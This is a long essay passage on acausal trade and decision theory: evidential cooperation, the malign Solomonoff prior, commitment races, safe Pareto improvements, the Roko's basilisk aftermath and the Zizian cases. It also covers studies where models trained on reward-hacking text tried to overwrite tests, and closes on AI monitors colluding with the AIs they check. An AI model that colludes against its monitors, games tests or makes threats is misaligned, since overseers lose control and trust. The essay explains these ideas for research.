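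In acausal trade, the hopeful version of the idea, agents that cannot communicate cooperate because each acts on its model of what the other would do in return.

### Cooperation in a large universe

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people who know that they think alike each choose, without communicating, between giving everyone else $2 and taking $5 for themselves. If everyone gives, each gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. A follower of CDT takes, because taking pays $5 more whatever the others do. But suppose each of the other 19 is more likely to give, by a probability d, if you give. By giving, you can then expect an extra $38 × d from them, which exceeds the $5 you forgo if d is more than about 13 percentage points. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, d had to be about 43 points,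 because there was only one other player.

Oesterheld argues that we are already in a game like this with strangers. The universe is probably large enough to contain many civilisations that we will never observe, and some of their members presumably think about decisions as we do. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can do 1 more unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value things like art and science. Elsewhere, someone who cares only about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each can take her own decision to serve the other's values as evidence that the other will do the same.

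In the simplest version of Oesterheld's calculation, the agents' choices match perfectly. Each agent can produce b units of value for herself, or c units for each of k agents chosen at random. If everyone helps others, each agent receives k × c units on average, so helping is better whenever k × c exceeds b. An agent who follows this rule gives no priority to her own values. Oesterheld concludes that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values.

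The agents you help do not need to be able to help you, because your decision is also evidence about what other agents will do, and some of those agents can help you. No one needs to check that the others have kept their side of the bargain, just as you don't need to see your twin's move before you cooperate.

Oesterheld concludes from this that people should promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. They should also try to ensure that superintelligent AIs reason well about decision theory, since such AIs would be better at working out what distant agents want. The argument also makes campaigning for your own values at the expense of other people's look less useful, because similar agents elsewhere would be campaigning for theirs.

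### How much there is to gain

Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats it as a bargaining problem. Treutlein uses "acausal trade" for the more general idea that agents could negotiate by simulating one another, which probably only superhuman AIs could do. ECL relies on similarity between agents instead of simulation, so humans might be able to take part.

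In his first example, Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob, in another universe, has 5. Each cares about what happens in both universes. Each unit spent on Alice's aims in either universe is worth 1 to her. Bob's aims have diminishing returns within each universe, so spending x units on them in one universe is worth √(2x) to him. The table compares acting alone with one possible trade.

| | Alice's spending | Bob's spending | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
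|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 10 on her aims | 5 on his aims | 10 | 3.16 |
| Trade | 8 on her aims, 2 on his | 3 on her aims, 2 on his | 11 | 4 |

Both gain, because the first units that Alice spends on Bob's aims do him more good than the last units he was spending on them himself. But other trades would also leave both better off. They range from the best one for Alice, which is worth almost 12.5 to her and barely helps Bob, to the best one for Bob, which is worth almost 4.47 to him and barely helps Alice. Because they cannot talk, they cannot bargain over which trade to make. They have to settle on the same one separately, and if they settle on different ones, they waste some of the possible gain.

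Treutlein suggests that Alice and Bob might both choose the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here it would give Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. The solution follows from a few plausible axioms, so distant agents might each arrive at it, much as players in Schelling's coin game arrive at "heads". However, it requires a baseline from which to measure gains, and it is unclear what the baseline should be when nobody negotiates. With more than two parties, some can occasionally do better by making a separate deal without the others.

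Treutlein then adds uncertainty about who else exists. When there are very many agents, what an agent does for its own values matters very little to it compared with what all the others do. Suppose there are two value systems, and you think that a fraction p of the other agents share yours. A compromise is good for your values only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

G is what your values gain when an agent with the other values compromises, and L is what your values lose when an agent who shares them compromises. The next table uses Treutlein's formulas to show how much each side gains over acting alone when their positions are symmetric. In the middle column, value grows with the square root of the resources spent. In the last column, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, and each agent has a billion units to spend.

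| Share p with your values | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

Trade is barely worthwhile under square-root returns unless an agent expects to find many others whose values differ from its own. Logarithmic returns make it worthwhile with fewer such agents, because each side can give up most of its resources and lose very little by its own standards.

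### How much correlation, and whose values?

One objection to ECL is that your choice may be evidence only about near-copies of you, who share your values and so have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that minds with very different values can use the same decision theory, and that even weak correlations can justify cooperating if there are enough of them. If your cooperation is evidence that each of a billion agents is one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

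In Treutlein's model, large numbers do not fully answer the objection, because adding more agents increases the losses from compromise as fast as the gains. Your decision is also evidence about what agents who share your values will do, and your values lose if those agents all compromise. The gain therefore depends on how strongly you are linked to agents with other values compared with agents who share yours. Suppose that half of all agents share your values, but that they are nine times as likely as the rest to reason as you do. Then 90% of the agents whose choices are linked to yours share your values, and with square-root returns the gain falls from 41% to 0.6%.

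Treutlein does not try to explain how to measure these correlations. He points out that an agent cannot work out the correlation first and then choose, because the other agent is trying to do the same and each one's conclusion depends on the other's. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, wrote that this problem was connected to his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans, and that earlier writing had paid it too little attention.

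It is also unclear whose values should count. Oesterheld excludes agents who are indifferent to what happens in our part of the universe, because nobody can trade with them. He proposes using evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution to guess what the remaining agents want. Adding up their values requires a common scale. Treutlein warns that some standard ways of setting that scale would leave certain agents worse off than if they had not joined the trade, so they would have no reason to take part.

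Researchers have continued to publish on ECL, but the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's original paper, says in its *Overview* of the subject that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

### Distant agents inside a predictor

Rolf Nelson had hoped that humans could influence an AI by making it uncertain whether it was in a simulation. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that agents in other universes might influence a predictor in a similar way. His argument concerns an ideal predictor that, like AIXI, considers every program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of running time. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior.

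Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument step by step:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life evolves in some of these.
2. The inhabitants work out that their universe has simple laws, and that predictors elsewhere therefore give weight to programs that simulate it.
3. They find places in their universe that a short program would be likely to read as its output, and take control of them.
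4. There they write accurate predictions of what someone in our universe will observe, so the program that contains them gains weight in our predictor.
5. When we rely on the predictor for an important decision, they write a false prediction that leads us to do what they want.

Xu estimates that it might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify a universe that produces such agents. A program that predicts by modeling our universe has to describe that universe and then locate within it the data that the predictor is receiving. The distant agents have to find the same data, but they can do so with a somewhat shorter description because they consider only predictors that somebody is using to make important decisions.

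The argument depends on how many bits the distant agents save. Xu guesses that they can ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions, which saves about 30 to 40 bits. Even a 10-byte universe takes 80 bits to describe, so on these figures the honest program wins. But Xu also guesses that it would take at least a megabyte to specify that someone is using this predictor for an important decision. If the distant agents can leave out even a small part of that description, their program wins easily.

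Some objections have fairly good answers. One objection is that a program that predicts well and later lies seems more complicated than one that only predicts well. But nobody has to write the lie into the program, because the agents inside it decide to lie for their own reasons. Another objection is that agents with opposite aims might cancel each other out, but one simple universe could have far more weight than its rivals.

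The blogger nostalgebraist raised a harder problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), which is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. Agents inside a program therefore cannot use it or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could find out what to write. A commenter replied that the agents only need a more efficient way of making the same predictions, and that faster and slower methods exist for almost any problem.

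In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) partly withdraws an earlier objection that the argument does not describe an attack. The objection was that if the evidence really suggests we are in a simulation, a good predictor should give that possibility weight, and so should we. But a predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it is predicting. It therefore treats it as unlikely that its data come from a machine on an inhabited planet rather than from, say, the inside of a star. A hypothesis about distant agents who care only about decision makers makes that source likely, so the predictor gives the hypothesis more weight than we would.

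Wyeth still doubts the attack would work in practice. The attackers' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. Any predictor people could build would only approximate the ideal one, and the argument may not apply to the approximation.

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that a predictor's owner could refuse to be influenced, as followers of FDT refuse blackmail, so that nobody would bother to try. Another replied that an agent can decide to ignore a threat, but it needs beliefs about the world to decide anything, and here those beliefs are corrupted. I find this reply persuasive, because refusing blackmail works if you know what the blackmailer will do, and a corrupted predictor would give you false information about that too.

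### Commitment races

Agents that can predict each other may do great harm without deception. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a bully whenever it expects resisting to be worse, even if the bully created the problem on purpose. Others therefore have a reason to commit to bullying it, and it has a reason to commit to resisting before they do. Kokotajlo worries that such agents will commit too soon, with disastrous results.

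In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can hold firm or swerve. The table shows the payoffs from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), with yours listed first.

| | Other driver holds firm | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You hold firm | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| You swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the other driver can see that you have committed to holding firm, her best move is to swerve, and you get 5. So each driver wants to commit first. But suppose each commits to holding firm half the time, without seeing what the other has done. They crash in a quarter of cases and average 0 points each. If both swerved, each would get 3, and even a driver who always swerves gets at least 1.

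An AI that can predict its opponent can still face this problem. If it checks before committing and finds that the opponent will hold firm, its best response is to swerve. It may therefore prefer to commit before thinking about the opponent at all, and the opponent may do the same.

An agent that refuses all threats does well against a blackmailer who adapts to the victim's policy, but it can do badly in the game of Chicken, where each side can regard the other's firmness as the threat and neither may adapt. If two AIs have to agree on how to divide $10, and each sincerely believes that it deserves $6 and has resolved never to be bullied into taking less, both get nothing.

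Updateless decision theory does not solve the problem either. Let y be the probability that the other driver swerves. The expected payoff is 5y − 9(1 − y) for holding firm and 3y + (1 − y) for swerving, so holding firm is better if y is above 5/6, or about 83%. An updateless agent chooses a policy using its original probabilities and keeps to it. If two such agents are each initially 90% sure that the other will swerve, and consider only these two policies, both hold firm and crash, even if each learns that the other is committed. An updateless agent could instead adopt the policy of swerving whenever it learns that its opponent has committed, but an opponent who can predict this has a strong incentive to commit. Whether an updateless agent does well therefore depends on how accurate its initial beliefs about other agents were.

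Yudkowsky expects capable agents to find a way out of commitment races. Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably handle them well, but is not confident that the AIs people build will. One proposed remedy is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see what the other intends and withdraw. This could help AIs that are in contact, but distant agents could not see each other's commitments during the delay.

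### Making failed threats cheaper

Another approach accepts that agents will sometimes carry out threats and tries to reduce the damage. An agent with a surrogate goal responds to threats against something of little value as if they were threats against what it really cares about. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy $1,000,000 worth of an AI's property unless it pays $1,000, and the AI would pay nine times out of ten. If the AI arranges to respond in the same way to a threat to delete a worthless file, the blackmailer can threaten the file instead and still expect to be paid nine times out of ten. In the tenth case she deletes the file and the AI loses nothing it originally valued, so its average loss falls from $100,900 to $900.

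A surrogate goal works only if the blackmailer knows about it and believes it is real. The AI must also give in to threats against the file as often as it would have to threats against its property. If it gives in less often, she will go back to threatening the property, and if it gives in more often, it will attract more threats. Deleting the file must be about as easy for her as destroying the property, because threats that are easier to carry out are more tempting to make. She must also want the money rather than the damage, because a blackmailer who enjoys hurting the AI has no reason to threaten the file instead.

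Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer developed a general theory of such arrangements in a 2022 paper. They call an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement if, however the parties would have played the original game, it is certain to leave nobody worse off and can leave someone better off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a simplified definition, which compares the original game with the new one after repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions from both until none are left. An action is strictly dominated if another action is better for the player whatever the others do. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if the two reduced games have the same structure and every outcome of the new one is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome of the original, with at least one strictly better for someone. Two games have the same structure if you can turn one into the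 other by renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

The guarantee depends on players never choosing strictly dominated actions and on their playing games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to predict who would have given way. This is useful in Chicken, where both drivers may expect to win and so reject a compromise.

In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, the second driver has a third option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 points and the second 0. She would never choose it, because swerving is always better for her. But before the game, the drivers can bind themselves to an agreement that uses it. Each writes "hold firm" or "swerve" on a slip of paper. They reveal the slips, then do what the agreement specifies for that combination. For example, if the first driver's slip reads "hold firm" and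 the second's reads "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives her 3 of his 8 points.

| What the slips say | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First holds firm, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second holds firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers still have the same reasons to hold firm or swerve. If each still holds firm half the time, both slips still read "hold firm" in a quarter of cases, but each driver's average payoff rises from 0 to 2.5. As with a surrogate goal, conflict is as frequent as before but does less harm.

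This agreement requires binding promises and a way to transfer payoffs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies improvements available to programs that can read each other's code. The programs work out their default outcome, then "renegotiate" by replacing it with one that is at least as good for both. In a game of Chicken, for example, two programs that would have crashed could both swerve instead. The definition guarantees only that a given pair of programs does at least as well with renegotiation as without it. The definition alone does not stop a programmer who expects renegotiation to prevent crashes from writing a more aggressive program.

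Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise the approach in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). They ask which of two games you should have Alice and Bob play tomorrow if you cannot predict how they would play either. They assume links between the outcomes of different games, for example that people play games with the same structure in the same way, and infer from these that one game must turn out better than another.

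Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how an outsider can make a safe improvement possible. In ordinary Chicken, with no option to concede, payments between the drivers cannot produce one, because every outcome except a crash already gives them the largest possible total, 6 points. But the drivers can agree that if both slips say "hold firm", they will both swerve and together pay 24 points to whoever holds a certain ticket. This leaves each of them with −9, the same as a crash. They sell the ticket to an outsider beforehand and share the price. If the buyer expects each driver to hold firm one time in six, the ticket is worth 24 × 1/36, or two-thirds of a point. The sale must not affect how the drivers play, so they must make no other commitments before it, the buyer must have no influence over them, and they must not learn the price until the game is over.

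To find out how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Agreements that combined slips with payments between the players worked in many more games than earlier methods and produced larger gains. But random games may not resemble the conflicts that AIs would actually have. A game also often has several safe improvements that favour different players, and if the players cannot agree on one, they are left with the original game. Allowing payments tended to make agreement harder, because the players could then also argue about how to divide the gains.

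## Community norms on dangerous ideas after the ban, 2015 to 2026

LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk ended in October 2015, and the site did not replace it with another special rule. Members have since posted openly about agents that bully one another by committing first, and about distant minds that might corrupt a predictor. Both subjects are close to the banned one, since they involve agents that gain influence because others model them.

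Some readers still find such ideas frightening. In 2023 Andrew Critch, who proved the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, told them on the forum that he had thought about acausal trade at length and didn't believe it contained any powerful information hazard that would survive careful reasoning. He expected distant agents to settle mostly on norms that resemble ordinary decency. He said he meant this as comfort. Readers have to take some of it on trust, because a person who had found a real hazard might say the same thing, but they can examine his reasons and reply to them, which they couldn't do during the ban.

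### Research that stays private

MIRI became more secretive in the same years. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed by default". MIRI would keep new results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected publication to have a particular safety benefit.

Soares worried that research meant to clear up basic confusions about how minds work might also show people how to build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He was not worried about blackmail by future AIs. Another concern was that researchers who expected to publish everything might avoid lines of thought that could turn out to be dangerous, which they could follow freely if they were able to keep the results private. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also takes time.

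A discovery about AI that could be misused was an information hazard in Bostrom's original sense, a risk from true and useful information. The case for keeping such a discovery secret is stronger than it was for the basilisk, because people can see how it could be misused without relying on an exotic decision theory.

Bostrom and two colleagues also gave a general argument for caution, based on what they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten researchers independently discover something that would be harmful to publish, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each decides alone, the most optimistic researcher in effect decides for all ten, and the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A group can avoid much of this risk by keeping results private until its members agree to release them.

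But secrecy also hides failure, because outsiders cannot spot flaws in research they never see. MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that the research it had been keeping private had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. For the previous two years, donors and other researchers had little to judge the work by except the reputations of the people involved. LessWrong members had faced the same difficulty in 2010, when they had to rely on Yudkowsky's judgement of an argument they were not allowed to discuss.

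A forum ban stops other people from discussing a question, whereas a researcher who keeps a laboratory notebook private leaves them free to work on it. MIRI's policy, like the private notebook, could slow the correction of MIRI's own mistakes without preventing anyone from answering a bad argument that was already public.

### Jessica Taylor's account

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, published a long account on LessWrong of her time at MIRI and around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and had close ties to MIRI. A former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation, had recently described psychological harm there, and Taylor thought parts of that story resembled her own.

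She had a psychotic episode in 2017 and was hospitalized. She connected it partly with the atmosphere at work, where people believed that a handful of them might decide the fate of the world and that careless talk could bring disaster closer. She wrote that colleagues kept research from one another and discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because they thought discussing it openly could make it arrive sooner. She left before Soares announced the 2018 policy, so she was describing an earlier, less formal practice.

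Many people replied, including current and former staff of MIRI and CFAR. Several disputed the comparison with Leverage and said their experience had been much healthier. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that Taylor had left out a circle of friends outside the two organisations, which in his view had encouraged people to break with ordinary ways of thinking to a dangerous degree. Taylor rejected this explanation of her illness, and Alexander later softened part of his argument.

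The exchange does not establish what made Taylor ill. Psychosis often first appears in early adulthood, when many people join such organisations, and work on the end of the world may attract people who are already anxious. Her testimony is better evidence about the secrecy, because she observed it directly and MIRI's own announcement a year after she left supports her account. Her testimony also points to a harm that the usual case for secrecy omits. People who are not allowed to describe a frightening idea to friends cannot easily find out whether those friends would think it silly. LessWrong readers who were upset by the basilisk during the ban had faced the same problem.

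### LaSota and the deaths linked to the Zizians

Six people died between 2022 and 2025 in incidents that the authorities link to a small group around Jack LaSota, a computer scientist who blogged under the name Ziz and came out of the same Bay Area community. Journalists call the group the Zizians. *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WTOP News, describes its members as bright young computer scientists who seem to hold radical views on AI, gender identity, veganism and the treatment of animals. LaSota's lawyers have told a court that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

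In a passage that The New York Times quoted in 2025, LaSota had written that she came to believe she would be "tortured until the end of the universe" by a coalition of unfriendly AIs if she kept trying to save the world. This reverses Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punished people for doing too little to save the world. LessWrong users had argued that nobody should act on any such threat because rival AIs could make opposite demands, but LaSota seems to have taken one of these threats seriously.

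Press accounts of her blog also describe a rule against ever giving in to extortion, whatever the consequences, because people who are sure to resist will face fewer threats. The reasoning resembles the argument for refusing blackmail in functional decision theory (FDT), but without the conditions Yudkowsky and Soares attached.

The first death came in 2022, during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California. Lind survived and killed Emma Borhanian, one of the group. On New Year's Eve that year, Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead in their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025. The same month, a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont killed David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, who was linked to the group.

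By early December 2026, no trial over any of these deaths appears to have begun. The table lists the main charges. The charges against the California defendants are less reliably sourced than the rest because they come from an aggregator's summary, HeadTopics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*.

| Defendant | Main charges | Response | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
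| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind, and murder over Borhanian's death | Not guilty | Case pending in California |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Not guilty | Case pending in California |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents, and separate gun charges | Denies the killings | Charged in Pennsylvania in June 2026 |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland | Not guilty | Pretrial hearings in Vermont |
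| Jack LaSota | Possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive | Not guilty | Awaiting federal trial in Maryland |
| Daniel Blank | Trespassing, and illegal possession of guns and drugs | Details unclear | State case in Maryland reportedly suspended |

### What prosecutors allege and defendants dispute

Michelle Zajko is the only person charged with killing her parents. WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, told reporters "We don't have a smoking gun" and described a case built from many smaller pieces of evidence. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a voice saying "Mom" as at least two people arrived at the house. Shell casings from the scene matched casings found behind Zajko's home in Vermont.

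According to PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026), investigators also say she bought a gun and disposable phones in the weeks before the shooting and left her usual phone in Vermont. They say they later recovered a list of mistakes that included leaving the casings behind. Rouse said he was very certain she was in the house, but that he did not know who was with her. Law&Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that the authorities do not know who fired the shots.

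In an April 2025 open letter, Zajko wrote that she did not murder her parents, and in court filings she has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. When Rouse announced the charges, Zajko was already in jail in Maryland and also faced a federal gun case in Vermont, where prosecutors say she supplied the gun that killed Maland. Formal talks about bringing her to Pennsylvania had not yet started.

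The Vermont case could end in a death sentence. Youngblut was driving the car that Maland stopped. Her lawyers dispute the official version of the shooting, and *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) quotes one who sees reasons to question the "accuracy and forthrightness" of law enforcement accounts. They also say they have seen little of the evidence. In Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026), Youngblut's lawyer complains of waiting 18 months for prosecutors to share it and fears that recordings on officers' personal phones could disappear.

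Judge Christina Reiss held the first hearing in more than a year on 28 September. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that she told both sides she would start supervising the exchange of evidence. She set another hearing for 23 November.

Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. Police arrested her in rural Maryland in February 2025 together with Zajko and Blank, after a landowner complained about people living in box trucks on his property. She was then a fugitive, having missed her court dates after her release on bail in a 2023 Pennsylvania case. Prosecutors in that case accused her of obstructing the investigation of the Zajkos' deaths.

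The federal gun charge against LaSota carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Moise (2026) in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*. The case stalled for some months while the court considered whether she was mentally fit to stand trial. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she chose to represent herself in November 2026. The judge had warned her that this would be a big mistake.

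Andy Ngo, a conservative activist who writes about the group with open hostility, is the source for two further developments. He reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that Maryland suspended its own gun case against LaSota in August and also suspended Blank's, which left Blank free of court restrictions. He reports in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release* that on 24 November the federal judge refused to release LaSota before trial, finding her a flight risk and a danger. Her former lawyer had argued that she had already spent about 20 months in jail and that the sentencing guidelines suggested 15 to 21 months.

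### Did decision theory help to cause the violence?

Some accounts of the group use LaSota's rule about extortion to explain the deaths. Someone who believes that giving in to one threat invites all the others may come to see a landlord's demand or a police stop as something to resist at any cost. But the rule can explain the killings only if the killers accepted it and acted on it, and no court has yet decided who most of them were.

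The alleged killings also have more ordinary explanations. Press reports trace the 2022 attack on Lind to a dispute over unpaid rent, and he died before he could testify against the people accused of it. If prosecutors are right about who killed him, silencing a witness would be motive enough. In Pennsylvania, Rouse has emphasised that Zajko had been estranged from her parents for most of a year, and that her mother sent her an apology a few hours before the shooting. The evidence he has described concerns guns, phones and casings. The Vermont shootout fits the rule best, since it began with an official demand, but the defence disputes the sequence of events.

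FDT does not support the rule as reported either. When the threatened harm is far worse than complying, the theory favours refusal only against someone who predicts refusals very accurately. A border agent who stops a car cannot predict the driver that accurately, and a landlord who wants his rent does not choose tenants by simulating them. The theory also concerns whether to comply with a demand, and it contains no general instruction to attack the person who makes it.

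People can act on a bad version of a theory, so the idea may still have had some influence. But many thousands of LessWrong readers have read the same arguments without hurting anyone, so the arguments alone cannot explain why a few people might have turned violent. Anna Salamon, the director of CFAR, told The New York Times that the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Such a belief makes almost any sacrifice seem small, whatever decision theory a person holds.

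The group had other unusual doctrines. HeadTopics, summarising Ngo's book, describes a belief that the two halves of the brain contain separate identities, which may differ in gender. Extreme veganism could also have created a sense of moral emergency, since someone who regards meat-eating as mass murder believes they live among millions of murderers. With so many possible influences in such a small group, nobody can isolate the effect of one. LaSota's writing shows that she took future punishment and extortion seriously, and it may have made refusing to back down sound rational to her readers. The public evidence so far does not show that her writing led any defendant to commit a particular crime.

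### The basilisk in popular culture

Most people who know of the basilisk learned of it through a joke. In 2015 the Canadian singer Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". She described the character as doomed to eternal torture by an AI, but also a bit like Marie Antoinette. In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun and found that she had already made it. Grimes said he was the first person in three years to understand it, and the two began a relationship.

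Newspapers then explained the basilisk to readers interested in a celebrity couple. The Conversation's article on the couple was among those that presented Roko's objection to a research plan as advice to obey the AI. Roko had also mentioned Musk in the original 2010 post.

Grimes returned to the theme later in 2018 with the song "We Appreciate Power". Its press release said that listening to the song would show support for future AI overlords, who would then be "less likely to delete your offspring". A play called *Roko's Basilisk* ran at a fringe festival in Washington the same year, and the television series *Black Mirror* alluded to the idea in a 2025 episode. The reporting on LaSota's blog also brought the idea back into the news in 2025, in a much grimmer context.

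These versions leave out the decision theory. The AI punishes people who did not help it, with no discussion of whether those people could have predicted its policy or whether the AI would gain anything by carrying out the threat. These omissions make the story easier to tell, but they also remove the conditions that make the threat implausible, so a listener who finds it frightening is given no way to refute it.

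Beth Singler's 2018 study applied the idea of implicit religion to the basilisk. The idea comes from the scholar Edward Bailey, who looked for what people commit themselves to, what holds a group together, and which intense concerns spread into the rest of life. The basilisk is easy to read this way because it has an all-powerful judge, a test that depends on what you knew and did, and a hell. The journalist David Auerbach had made a similar comparison in a 2014 *Slate* article, writing that for Yudkowsky and many LessWrong users the arrival of superintelligence amounts to the arrival of a machine God.

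Singler's approach explains why the story spread among people who had no interest in Newcomb's problem, since they already knew stories like it. It fits the forum's members less well. Most respondents to the 2016 survey had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment that organises a community's life. The approach also doesn't settle whether the argument is correct, because whether a belief resembles religion doesn't determine whether it is true. Anyone who wants to know whether a future AI would punish people still has to examine the AI's incentives and what its targets could know about it.

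### Stories about AIs as training data

Language models have given writers a new reason to be careful with such stories. A language model learns by predicting text, and developers then train it to act as an assistant. If the text is full of AIs that deceive and punish people, the model may learn that AIs behave this way and do the same. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". He suggested that developers filter such texts out of the training data or add more examples of AIs that behave well.

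This mechanism is causal. Roko's AI would have punished people because its policy had changed what they did before it existed, whereas a model that had learned the story could threaten someone merely because it was imitating the AI in it. Firm refusal would then offer much less protection, since an imitator might make threats whether or not they work. The objection that an AI gains nothing by punishing people for past choices would not help either, for the same reason.

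In January 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related effect using reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score during training without doing the task as intended. They generated documents that discussed this behaviour in Anthropic's own models but contained no demonstrations of it, and trained models on them. Models trained on documents describing frequent reward hacking became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Training on documents describing the opposite left such behaviour unchanged or reduced it. Further training with developers' standard methods removed the most severe effects.

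A larger experiment followed in January 2026. Cameron Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with different amounts of writing about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a larger effect, cutting the rate from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these differences but did not erase them.

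Both experiments changed models' behavior by changing only the text about AIs in their training data, so the worry is hard to dismiss. But the researchers added many documents written for the experiments, and the models in the 2026 study were small by industry standards. Neither study isolated the effect of stories about AIs that punish people who failed to help them. A few thousand pages about Roko's basilisk are a tiny part of a large model's training data, and many of them explain why the threat would fail.

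The results also give little support to a new ban. Science fiction had depicted murderous machines for decades before LessWrong existed, so silence on one forum would barely change the training data. Developers can filter their own data, as Turner proposed, without stopping anyone from discussing the idea. Descriptions of well-behaved AIs had the larger effect in the 2026 experiment, so writing more of them may do more good than deleting descriptions of badly behaved ones.

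## Would a superintelligent AI spare humans as part of a bargain? 2022 to 2026

Some people who expect AIs to escape human control have used acausal reasoning to argue that superintelligent AIs would cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Others have used it to support the hope that a superintelligent AI would keep humans alive in exchange for something that humans elsewhere could give it.

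### AIs that cooperate without us

One idea for controlling AIs we can't trust is to make them watch each other. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that this fails once the AIs can reason about each other's code. He imagines that humans ask one AI to design nanomachines and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it approves the design.

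Yudkowsky thinks humans can't join such a deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If humanity shared the world with 20 superintelligences that had different goals, he would expect them to cooperate "with each other but not with humanity".

Humans could try to make the checker a better offer than the designer did. Suppose they offer it a share r of the universe for reporting the design, and the checker thinks it has a probability q of getting its half if it stays quiet. It does better to stay quiet if q/2 is greater than r. Even if humans offered 1%, q would only have to exceed 2%. But this assumes that the checker wants as much of the universe as it can get. If 1% was enough for everything it wanted, it would choose whichever partner was more likely to keep its promise.

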